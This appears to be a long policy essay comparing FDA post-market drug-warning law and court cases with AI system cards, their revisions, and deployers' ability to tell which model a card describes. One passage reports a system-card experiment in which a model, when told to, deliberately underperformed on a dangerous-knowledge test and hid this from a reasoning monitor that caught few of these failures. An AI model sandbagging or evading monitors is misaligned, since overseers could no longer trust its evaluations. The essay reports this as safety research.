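Suppose a patient's liver tissue starts to die while she is taking a new drug whose label mentions only hepatitis, and her doctor tells the manufacturer. The manufacturer's next duty depends on whether the reaction is "serious" and "unexpected", as defined in *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the US Code of Federal Regulations. A reaction is serious if it causes death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect, or if it may need treatment to prevent one of these. It is unexpected if the current label does not list it or lists only a milder or vaguer version.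 The patient's reaction is serious, and it is unexpected because the death of liver tissue is more severe than hepatitis.

The manufacturer must report a serious and unexpected reaction to the FDA within 15 calendar days of first hearing about it. It must investigate promptly and report any new information within 15 days of receiving it. Other reactions go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and then annual.

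The 15-day reporting period starts when the manufacturer receives the information, even if it doubts that the drug caused the harm. It must review information from any source, including foreign reports and unpublished papers, and must have written procedures for doing so. Textron had no such obligation when its lawyer received the letter about an earlier golf-car death. A company that only distributes the drug can send what it hears to the manufacturer within five calendar days instead of reporting to the FDA, but it must record the date. A cloud host that hears from an insurer about strange behaviour in a model could pass the information to the developer in the same way.

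The regulation also makes it easier for a manufacturer to report early, because a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the manufacturer may deny that it did. If the manufacturer fails to keep records or make reports, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug.

Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires manufacturers to summarize each year any significant new information that might affect the label, and to describe what they have done or plan to do about it, such as adding a warning. This makes it harder for a company to collect troubling reports for years without deciding what they mean.

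### How much evidence a new warning needs

Reports go to the FDA, but doctors and patients learn about a risk mainly when the label changes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 201.57*, 2017), a manufacturer must warn of an important danger to patients once it has "reasonable evidence" that the danger is linked to its drug, even if it has not proved that the drug causes the harm.

The evidence needed to add a risk to a drug label depends on the section. According to the FDA (2008), warnings require "reasonable evidence" that the drug is responsible, and the list of adverse reactions requires "some basis to believe" that it is.

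| Part of the label | What goes there | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed warning | Certain serious risks, especially of death or serious injury, if the FDA requires a box | Ordinarily clinical data; serious harm to animals can be enough if there are none |
| Contraindications | Situations in which the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit | A known hazard, not a theoretical possibility |
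| Warnings and precautions | Other clinically significant reactions and hazards, and what to do about them | Reasonable evidence of a causal association |
| Adverse reactions | Unwanted effects of the drug | Some basis to believe that the drug caused them |

A doctor can learn something about how likely and how severe a risk is from its position on the label. A warning must describe precautions, such as changing the dose, and give the frequency of an adverse reaction if this is known and necessary for safe use. It may cover hazards that the FDA expects from the drug's class, even if nobody has yet seen them in this drug. If doctors commonly prescribe a drug for a purpose that the label does not recommend, the FDA can require a warning about that use.

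Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected when the FDA proposed using the same thresholds to decide when a manufacturer *may* add a warning on its own initiative. It argued that a company required to warn once it has reasonable evidence could still be allowed to warn with less, and that the proposal would delay early warnings. The FDA worried that speculative warnings would discourage people from using beneficial drugs and distract from more important risks. The FDA has a good point about drugs, because a patient who refuses treatment may become seriously ill. Its argument is weaker when the recipient of a warning only needs to take a minor precaution, such as removing a tool that a chatbot hardly uses.

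### Changing the label before the FDA agrees

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval before it changes a label. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application) makes an exception for certain safety changes. The manufacturer can add or strengthen a warning and start using the new text as soon as the FDA receives it. The FDA reviews the change afterwards and may reject it. The exception also covers instructions that make the drug safer to use and the removal of unsupported claims, but not the weakening of a warning.

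The change must reflect "newly acquired information". The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 314.3* (2011) defines this as data, analyses or other information that the manufacturer has not previously submitted to the FDA. A new analysis of previously submitted data counts if it reveals a different type of risk, or a more severe or frequent one, than earlier submissions did. A manufacturer that has submitted ten injury reports one at a time can therefore change the label if it later finds a pattern in them that reveals such a risk.

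The exception does not cover "Highlights", the summary at the top of the label, which includes a shortened version of any boxed warning. Changes to Highlights generally need approval first, so for a while the full text may contain a new warning that the summary lacks. This is a problem because busy doctors presumably read the summary more often than the rest of the label.

After the FDA approves or authorises a change to one of the main safety sections, the label's Highlights must list the section and the month of the change for at least a year. The label also gives the date of its latest revision. The manufacturer must promptly update its advertising to match the new text.

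Before 2007 the FDA could not order a manufacturer to revise a drug's label. That year Congress gave it the power to do so in response to safety information found after approval. Once the FDA notifies a manufacturer of such information, the manufacturer has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why it thinks no change is needed. If they can't agree, the FDA may order a change.

A doctor who has prescribed a drug for years has little reason to reread its label, so manufacturers also send letters to prescribers, sometimes at the FDA's request. A federal rule sets different envelope headings so that doctors can distinguish letters about a significant health hazard, marked "Important Drug Warning", from letters about other label changes or corrections to earlier advertising.

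### Who is responsible for the wording

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to her local clinic with a migraine in April 2000. A physician assistant gave her Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan by "IV push", which means injecting it directly into a vein. Some of the drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her hand and then her forearm. An IV drip would have almost eliminated this risk, because the saline does not flow properly if the tube is in the wrong place.

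The label warned about gangrene and amputation and stated that a drip was usually preferable for irritant drugs, but it had no specific warning about IV push. A Vermont jury found the label inadequate and awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the court reduced to account for her settlement with the clinic. The assistant had exceeded the recommended dose and kept injecting after Levine complained of pain, but the jury did not accept that these errors excused Wyeth.

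Wyeth replied that the FDA had approved the label and that it could not have added the warning. Federal law displaces, or "pre-empts", a state claim when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument by six votes to three, because a manufacturer is responsible for its label at all times and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning before getting the FDA's approval. Wyeth had known of a similar amputation since 1967, and there was evidence of at least 20 before Levine's. If it had analysed those cases together, it could have added a stronger warning.

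The strongest objection to the ruling was that it let a jury that had seen only one badly injured patient overrule the FDA, which weighs a drug's risks against its benefits for all patients. In 2006 the FDA had said that its approval set both a minimum and a maximum for drug warnings. The Court gave this statement little weight, partly because the FDA had reversed its earlier position without inviting comments. More importantly, the Vermont courts had found no sign that the FDA had given more than passing attention to IV push, so its approval of the label was weak evidence that the warning about IV push was adequate.

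In a separate opinion in *Wyeth v. Levine*, Justice Breyer (2009) wrote that state tort law can sometimes help the FDA uncover unknown hazards. He also stressed that the Court had not decided what would happen if the FDA adopted a specific regulation with the force of law.

Congress has never expressly barred state claims over prescription drug labels, but it has barred some claims over pesticide labels. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Monsanto could not be liable under state law for failing to warn about the alleged cancer risks of its weedkiller Roundup (CBS News, *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto in case over cancer risks from weedkiller Roundup*, 2026). Law360's *The Moments That Shaped The Monsanto Decision* reports that the vote was seven to two and that the ruling rested on a federal statute. Whether a federal rule on AI warnings would allow state claims would therefore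 depend on how Congress wrote it.

### When a manufacturer offers the wrong warning

*Albrecht* concerned Fosamax, Merck's osteoporosis drug. Fosamax slows the breakdown of old bone, which helps prevent fractures. But this may also stop tiny cracks from healing, so that in rare cases a thigh bone breaks completely with very little force. One 70-year-old woman heard a pop and felt her leg give way as she turned to unlock her front door.

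In 1990 and 1991, Merck's scientists discussed whether the company's drug Fosamax might cause fractures, and Merck mentioned the risk to the FDA when it applied for approval. Because the risk was only theoretical, the 1995 label left it out. Merck then began to receive reports of fractures. One doctor wrote that hospital staff were calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture". Merck's statistical analysis of the reports found a significant incidence of thigh fractures, and medical journals published case studies.

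In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to let it add the fractures to the list of adverse reactions and a longer discussion of them to the section on precautions. The FDA allowed the first change but rejected the second, because Merck had written about "stress fractures", which might not be clearly related to the injuries in the medical literature. The FDA invited Merck to revise and resubmit the proposal, but Merck withdrew the application and used the exception for early changes to add the fractures to the adverse reactions. By the time the FDA ordered a proper warning in 2011, it had explained that most doctors think of a stress fracture as minor.

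More than 500 patients sued over fractures they had suffered between 1999 and 2010. Merck argued that the FDA's 2008 rejection showed the agency would have refused any warning. The Supreme Court held that, to win with this argument, a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning state law required, and that the FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this. According to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*, all nine justices agreed with the outcome.

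Justice Alito and the two justices who joined his opinion were more sympathetic to manufacturers. Alito pointed out that since 2007 the FDA has had to act when it learns of new safety information that it thinks belongs on a label. If the FDA has all the evidence and does nothing, it may have decided that no warning is justified. This is a reasonable inference when the FDA has studied the question closely, but as Levine's case illustrates, a regulator can also fail to act because it never studied the question closely.

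The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled against Merck in 2024. According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, the appeals court could not tell whether the FDA had rejected the 2008 proposal for lack of evidence or because Merck had described the wrong injury. In a close case, the court had to choose the reading that let the patients sue. Bloomberg Law's *Fosamax Warning Label Dispute Won’t Get Renewed High Court Look* (2025) reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in June 2025. The appeals court's ruling revived 1,046 cases, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won’t Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025).

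A related appeals decision, *Hickey v Hospira Incorporated* (2024), puts the burden on the manufacturer to show that its information did not qualify for an early change. This gives companies a good reason to analyse what they know and report it clearly to the FDA. Merck's trouble with "stress fractures" also shows why developers should describe risks precisely. A notice that a model has "improved debugging skills" would not warn an insurer that the model can break into the insurer's claims software.

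Makers of generic drugs, by contrast, cannot strengthen a warning on their own, because the Supreme Court held by five votes to four in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that they must use the same label as the brand-name drug. Federal law therefore overrides most failure-to-warn claims against them, so a patient's right to sue can depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or a generic. The FDA (2013) proposed letting generic manufacturers make temporary label changes before review, but withdrew the proposal in 2018. A company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model could not use the generic makers' defence, because no comparable rule stops it from adding a warning to the developer's documents.

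### How often serious risks appear late

Trials miss rare reactions for a simple statistical reason. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and the manufacturer tests it on 3,000 people. The chance of seeing at least one case is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26,

so about three trials in four would find nothing. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer liver failure. Trials also tend to leave out patients with several illnesses, who may be most at risk.

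*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser et al., 2002) found that of 548 new drugs the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 56, or about 10 per cent, later received a new boxed warning or were withdrawn from the market. After adjusting for the many drugs that were still fairly new when the study ended, the paper estimated that a new drug had a 20 per cent chance of one or the other within 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

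*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) found a higher rate in a later group of drugs. Of 222 drugs followed for a median of 11.7 years, 71 (32 per cent) had at least one serious safety event after approval. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 new or expanded boxed warnings and 59 FDA safety communications.

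The two rates are not directly comparable, because Lasser and colleagues did not count safety communications. A higher count can also mean that a regulator is looking harder. Still, late discovery is common even after long, expensive trials. Downing and colleagues also found more events among drugs that the FDA had approved through its accelerated pathway or close to a deadline. This does not show that haste caused the problems, since urgent drugs may be riskier to begin with.

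There is no comparable figure for AI models, and we can't infer one from the drug data. A median delay of 4.2 years is a modest part of a successful drug's time on the market, but OpenAI released three major models between July and November 2026. If warnings about AI models had to wait years for reports to accumulate, they would often come after most deployers had stopped using the model.

### Whether doctors act on warnings

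Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause dangerous heart rhythms in patients who had certain other conditions or took certain medicines. In June 1998 the FDA strengthened the boxed warning against giving it to these patients, and the manufacturer sent letters to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley and colleagues, 2000) compared prescriptions at three sites in the year before these actions and the year after. The share of users who should not have been taking the drug fell by two percentage points at each site, from 26 to 24 per cent, 30 to 28 per cent, and 60 to 58 per cent. The manufacturer withdrew cisapride from general sale in the United States in 2000.

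Other warnings have had much larger effects, though not always the intended ones. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina et al., 2012) reviewed 49 studies covering 16 drugs or drug classes. When the FDA advised doctors to monitor patients more closely, use of the drug generally fell, while monitoring rose only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced prescriptions for other groups too. Repeated warnings tended to have larger but delayed effects, and they discouraged doctors from starting new patients on a drug more than they led existing patients to stop. About a third of the studies concerned antidepressants, which limits the review's breadth.

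The antidepressant warnings are the most disputed example. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning that the drugs could increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and it urged doctors to watch young patients closely. *Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu et al., 2014) analysed records from 11 US health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 per cent lower than expected, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs in this group were about 22 per cent higher than expected. Use also fell among adults, whom the warning did not address. The number of deaths by suicide did not change.

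*Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai et al., 2024) reviewed the 11 studies with the strongest designs. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients for suicidal thoughts, and it found no increase in monitoring. Several found less treatment for depression, followed by more poisonings and suicides. None of this evidence is experimental. Poisonings include accidents and leave out many suicide attempts, media coverage may have frightened families more than the label did, and suicide rates have many causes. But the fall in treatment appears in several independent datasets, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

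Warnings seem to work best when people can respond by using less of a product, and worst when they require continuing or selective care. The cisapride warning required doctors to check each patient's other medicines and conditions every time. An insurer only has to follow "remove the tool that runs code" once. "Watch the chatbot for unusual behaviour" is more like the request to monitor young patients, and the insurer may well ignore it or abandon a useful product. This comparison is only suggestive because businesses are not doctors, but a developer could reasonably put a specific, one-off precaution first in a notice.

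### Labels that list too much

A manufacturer has good reason to list every possible side effect, because patients may sue over a missing one but rarely over an unnecessary one. *A Quantitative Analysis of Adverse Events and "Overwarning" in Drug Labeling* (Duke et al., 2011) used software to count the side effects on 5,602 US drug labels and found more than 500,000, an average of about 70 per label. One label listed 525, and the most commonly prescribed drugs had around 100 each.

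The FDA had already observed in its *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug* (2006) that labels had become longer and more complex, which made it harder for doctors to find specific information or pick out what mattered most. Highlights was part of the solution. The newer format also adds a table of contents and numbered sections, and puts information in order of clinical importance, according to the FDA's *Prescribing Information Resources*.

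Duke and colleagues studied labels rather than the doctors who read them, so the number of side effects on a label doesn't prove that doctors miss the serious ones. A complete list may also be useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a drug can cause a rare rash. But it is hard for one document to serve as both a reference and a warning. The FDA separated the two within the label, which seems better than deleting the reference material. A developer could likewise keep every odd result in its model's documentation and send notices only about the few that should change what deployers do.

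### What carries over to general models

Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, uses drug regulation to argue that product liability can cope with AI. Sharkey disagrees with critics who say that AI needs entirely new rules because it learns and changes after release, since something similar already happens with drugs. Trials produce a lot of information, but much more emerges when a larger and more varied population takes the drug. This new evidence should feed back into the rules, either because the manufacturer takes it to the FDA or because injured patients sue and bring it to light.

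Sharkey proposes that courts ask what the regulator has already considered. A claim based on evidence of a new risk that the FDA has not yet weighed should proceed, but federal law should displace a claim that merely reopens a judgement the FDA has made. A manufacturer can then gain protection by giving the FDA the information it has. Where no regulator has worked out what to require, Sharkey sees tort law as a transitional system that uncovers risks until someone can write better rules. Her example is fracking, whose dangers were poorly understood when energy companies began to use it widely.

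The argument works especially well for latent capabilities, because a latent capability was in the model all along, like the effect of Fosamax on bone, and only the knowledge of it is new. When an AI system retrains itself, the product changes too. The FDA now lets makers of some AI medical devices specify future modifications and assess their risks in advance, then make them without a new application each time. Sharkey discusses this as a way to handle systems that keep changing, but it would not help with a latent capability, because no one can specify in advance a capability that has not yet been discovered.

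Sharkey's system depends on a regulator. The FDA approves the text of a drug label, and it rejected Merck's proposed warning because the wording made a grave injury sound minor. No US agency approves the documents that accompany a general AI model. A developer can therefore describe a capability as mildly as it likes, and it gains no legal protection by reporting the evidence. But it also can't blame a regulator for its own failure to warn, as Wyeth and Merck tried to do. Sharkey argues that light review by the FDA should leave ample room for claims against makers of AI medical devices. By the same reasoning, nothing displaces claims against developers of general AI models, which get no such review.

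Tort suits also reveal only the risks that people sue over. Sharkey acknowledges that product liability usually covers physical injuries, while many of the harms people associate with AI, such as damage to reputations, are not physical. An insurer that loses only money will often have no tort claim, so a court may never hear what happened to it.

Developers could use several features of drug labels even without a regulator. A developer could grade its findings so that a deployer can quickly see whether a capability is a confirmed danger in ordinary use or a result that one tester obtained once. It could date every revision and list recent changes at the top for a year, which would help an insurer that last read the documents when it built its chatbot. A notice could also cover closely related models that the developer has not yet tested separately, as some drug warnings cover a whole class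 of drugs.

The "reasonable evidence" threshold also carries over to AI in principle, although how much evidence an AI notice should require is a separate question. In one respect, a developer can gather evidence more easily than a drug company. It can run the same model a hundred times with a code tool and a hundred times without one, and may have an answer within days, whereas a drug company can't give a patient the same illness again to find out whether the drug caused her liver to fail. A developer therefore has less excuse for leaving a suspicion unresolved for years.

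Drug regulators can count injuries more easily than AI developers can. A patient with a broken thigh goes to hospital, and a doctor may notice that other patients with the same injury took the same drug. A company whose database has been copied may not discover the theft or learn which model the thief used. Developers also shouldn't start by counting injuries when a capability could do great damage the first time anyone used it. They need reports of near misses and surprising test results. The closest equivalent in drug regulation is the use of animal studies to justify a boxed warning when there are no clinical data.

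A drug is also the same substance in every bottle, while a model's behaviour depends on its tools, instructions, safeguards and any fine-tuning. A warning that is true of the insurer's chatbot may be irrelevant to a translation service built on the same model. Patients differ too, so drug labels describe the conditions under which a risk arises, such as kidney disease or use of another medicine. A notice to deployers could similarly name the tools and permissions that bring out a capability.

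A drug label is written for particular uses. A contraindication means that the risk outweighs the benefit, which nobody can judge without knowing what the drug is for. A general model has no list of approved uses, and one deployer may want the same skill that endangers another. The developer therefore often can't say whether a deployer should stop using the model, but it can report what the model did and under what conditions, so that the deployer can weigh this against its own use.

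## What system cards tell deployers and how well they serve them

A deployer usually has a card from the developer describing what a general model can do, but no approved label. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in a paper that circulated in 2018 and was published in 2019. They wanted every model to come with a short document giving its intended uses and its test results, broken down by group of people and conditions of use. Most models at the time did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. A smile detector's card could report whether it worked as well on older men as on younger women, and a camera maker could check those results for the groups that bought its cameras.

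A general model can draft letters, read contracts and attack computer networks, so a short list of uses and error rates can't describe it. Its behaviour also depends on the software around it. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) traces the system card to Meta, which argued that documenting the model alone leaves too much out because risk arises along the whole path from data to model to product.

But a developer's system card describes the developer's own system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have, so the same model behaves differently on the two services. No developer can write a system card for the insurer's chatbot, so the insurer has to combine the card's information about the model with what it knows about its own tools.

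### Cards for openly shared models

Most cards contain much less information than those of the largest developers. Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations. By August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), about 67 per cent of the models on the site had a card, and the median card was about 238 words long. Many of these models are probably experiments or small variants of other models, so these figures cover few models that an insurer would consider.

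Popular models have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 of these cards and found a median length of about 1,040 words. Seventeen included sample code, but only 12 had anything on intended uses, limits, risks or misuse. The cards seem more useful for getting a model running than for deciding whether to use it.

Widely used models aren't always well documented either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that some had sparse documentation and others had extensive documentation, with versions from DeepSeek and Mistral in both groups. The paper also describes a "hidden heritage problem", in which developers often build one model with the help of another but rarely disclose this in a standard way, so a deployer can't tell whether a model's refusals and other safety behaviour came from another model.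 This lack of disclosure would also weaken a notice about a latent capability found by the original model's developer, because deployers of models derived from it may not realise that the finding could apply to them.

### What the most detailed cards reveal about testing

The cards for leading hosted models contain far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September, gives a fair idea of how hard OpenAI tried to draw out the model's abilities. In one test, the company's security experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The model had the browser's source code, web access, debugging tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours it broke into a version that the experts later found lacked some of the browser's normal protections. It took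 another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release.

A deployer can compare these conditions with its own. The insurer's chatbot might run as a single agent for a few minutes at a time, without the source code for the claims software, so the browser result shows what the model could do under much more favourable conditions. Without knowing the test conditions, the insurer would know only that the model can break into browsers, not which of its own settings matter.

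A test score can understate what a model knows if the model refuses to answer some of the questions. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how needed to create biological threats. The model scored 63 per cent, well below the 80 per cent that OpenAI treats as an indicative threshold, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. The lower score is closer to what a user would get from the model. The higher score is a cautious estimate of what the model knows, and it is more relevant to a deployer that plans to fine-tune the model, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

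OpenAI is candid about what its tests might have missed and describes the results as a lower bound, as it did in its documents on GPT-5.6. It also told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret. The experiment shows that Astra can hide deliberate failures when told to, but does not measure how often it would do so unprompted.

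The card also describes the limits of outside testing. The AI Security Institute examined whether people could monitor the model's reasoning, but it could not complete the tests of the model using tools and had little time for the others. The tool-use tests are the most relevant to the insurer's chatbot, which looks up claims and sends emails.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also helps deployers by explaining on its first page that, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5, these are one model with different levels of safeguards. A deployer of Fable 5.1, the more restricted version, therefore learns that the underlying model can do more than the product normally will.

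Anthropic has also tried to avoid understating dangerous abilities. According to Abraham and Bucknall, some dangerous-capability scores in the Claude Opus 4.7 card are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible precaution against weak elicitation, but a score may come from a version that no deployer can buy. The insurer can therefore treat it as a rough upper limit on what Anthropic's tests found, but not as a measurement of its own chatbot.

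### What developers change after release

Several developers now revise their cards. The change log for the GPT-6 Astra card has six entries from September 2026. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a clinical reasoning test, because earlier runs had used the wrong configuration. The other entries cover a renamed and revised section, new versions of some tests, and new appendices on two further models and on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. None of the six entries reports a newly discovered capability of GPT-6 Astra.

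A hospital that compared models in the first 19 days, before the HealthBench correction, may have relied on a wrong score. It could learn this from the change log only if it went back to the page. The log entry does not give the old or new figures, so the hospital would also need a saved copy of the original card to see how far the score had moved.

The dots appendix is closer to what deployers need. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and OpenAI describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities. OpenAI therefore documented a new scaffold around an existing model. A developer could do the same when an outsider's scaffold brings out an unexpected ability.

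Anthropic made a more consequential revision in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and had a change log by 11 June. Most changes were small, such as corrected figure labels and American spelling, but one concerned a safeguard that made Claude less effective at helping people build competing language models. The original wording, which readers quoted in the Hacker News thread *System Card*, stated that this safeguard would not be visible to users, unlike those for biology and cybersecurity. The revised card describes a safeguard that instead passes such requests to one of Anthropic's Opus models. Anthropic also removed wording that had set this safeguard apart from the model's others.

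A deployer that builds AI training software would have had good reason to care about that change, because under the first version its product could have given worse answers without any sign of the cause. The two-day revision shows that a developer can correct a long technical document quickly, but it recorded a change Anthropic had made to its safeguards rather than a discovery about the model.

Google's stated policy also doesn't commit it to updating a model card after a new finding about an unchanged model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google may update its cards from time to time, for example with new evaluations when it improves or revises the model. Deployers would be better off if developers promised to revise a card when they learn something important, whatever the source.

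Developers may also put new information into a separate document. OpenAI did this for the August version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers an update to two models released in September. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October, covers a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Separate documents make it clearer which results belong to which model, but a deployer that bookmarked the first GPT-6 card in September could easily miss the 7 October card, even if it was using one of the updated models.

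### Late and missing cards

Developers have sometimes published cards well after releasing the model. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Google had committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and suitable uses. A spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April. Google put off the detailed technical report until the model was generally available and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities.

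A deployer can build a product on a preview in two weeks, and it makes its most important choices about tools and permissions while building. Google might reply that a preview is a trial version and that early users accept some uncertainty, but that would be fair only if previews were used only for testing.

Other models have gaps in their documentation. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, covered one model from each of seven developers. It listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for DeepSeek R1. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover the Pro version. Such an omission matters because a deployer may assume that a card with a similar name describes its model.

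### Whether the card describes the model in use

Even a thorough card is of limited use if the deployer can't tell which model it describes. Developers of hosted models often offer both snapshot names, which refer to one fixed version, and aliases, which refer to whichever version the developer currently recommends. Over 19 months, DeepSeek moved the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases. An insurer that connected its chatbot to an alias could be using a different model a year later without having changed its own software.

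Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience, made without a public disclosure that ties it to a version and a date. The change can be to the model itself or to the filters, instructions and tools around it. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about what nine developers make public, including how they name versions, retire old models and connect safety tests to the models they sell. The average score was 44.4 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8.

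| What the developer makes public | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| The exact version that it tested for safety | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to match the model being served to its safety tests | 0 |

Despite the low scores, most developers publish substantial safety test results, but they don't reliably connect those results to the product. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, focuses on "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers connect to dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card to show which snapshot had produced the safety scores. If OpenAI later announced a latent capability in "gpt-5-thinking", a deployer would have the same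 trouble working out whether its snapshot was affected.

Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the model deployers use. It stated that it ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, and it gives that snapshot a fixed name. Outsiders still cannot verify that the model answering their requests is the one Anthropic tested.

Comparisons with older models can mislead too. OpenAI notes that the scores for earlier models in the GPT-6 Astra card may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores at launch. A deployer still using an early snapshot of GPT-5.6 Sol can't assume that the card's figures for that model apply to the snapshot.

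One person scored every developer for the Scorecard. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the developers independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed. The average also depends on which questions the researchers chose and how they weighted them. The zero in the last row is more trustworthy because the researchers searched current and archived documents for counterexamples before accepting it. The Scorecard measures disclosure, so a developer could score badly without having secretly changed a model.

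Cloud hosts complicate matters further. Together AI and Groq both offer the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but only Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the model. Precision can affect the model's behaviour. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but AWS listed it until 10 September, so deployers could still be using it there. A developer has less reason to keep testing a model it no longer sells directly, even though its duty to warn may well continue.

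Deployers could try to close the gap by testing the model themselves, but the developer's terms may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to cover it. Cohere, which did well on the Scorecard, explicitly prohibits benchmarking. An insurer that checks its own chatbot for dangerous behaviour is not competing with the developer, and a developer that objected would look unreasonable. Still, a cautious company lawyer might advise against publishing the results, and then other deployers would not learn from them.

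Better identification is technically possible, at least for open-weight models. The host Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a string of characters computed from the files that changes if the files change. A deployer could record the hash when it tests its product and check it again when a notice arrives. Hosted models with secret files are harder to identify this way because outsiders can't compute the hash, but a developer could at least put the snapshot name in every card and notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose specific triggers for disclosure.

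The Foundation Model Transparency Index rates major developers on a broad range of disclosures. According to Abraham and Bucknall, disclosure after deployment was among the weakest areas in its 2025 edition. STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, would make it easier to compare elicitation across developers. With a common format, deployers that use several models would know where to look in each report, but they would still need another way to learn when a result had changed.

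### Whether deployers read cards

*Learning From the Best*, *Silent Updates* and the other studies of cards described above examine what developers write. None of them followed deployers to see whether they read a card, understood it and changed a product because of it, so the studies can't show whether a card's warnings worked.

Some people who read system cards have unusual interest and expertise. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is a long commentary published four days after the GPT-6.2 system card appeared, and it skips the many parts that looked as expected. Turner (2026) spent part of a weekend on 16 pages about biology for *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. A product manager at the insurer has less interest and expertise, and also has other work to do.

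The length of system cards is a serious obstacle for deployers. The June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is 319 pages long, which would take more than ten hours to read at two minutes a page. Anthropic published a card for the next version less than three months later. Most deployers would sensibly read the summary and perhaps search for a few words. Raman, Shen and colleagues warn in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) that transparency does not guarantee accountability and can do harm if people must work too hard to benefit from it.

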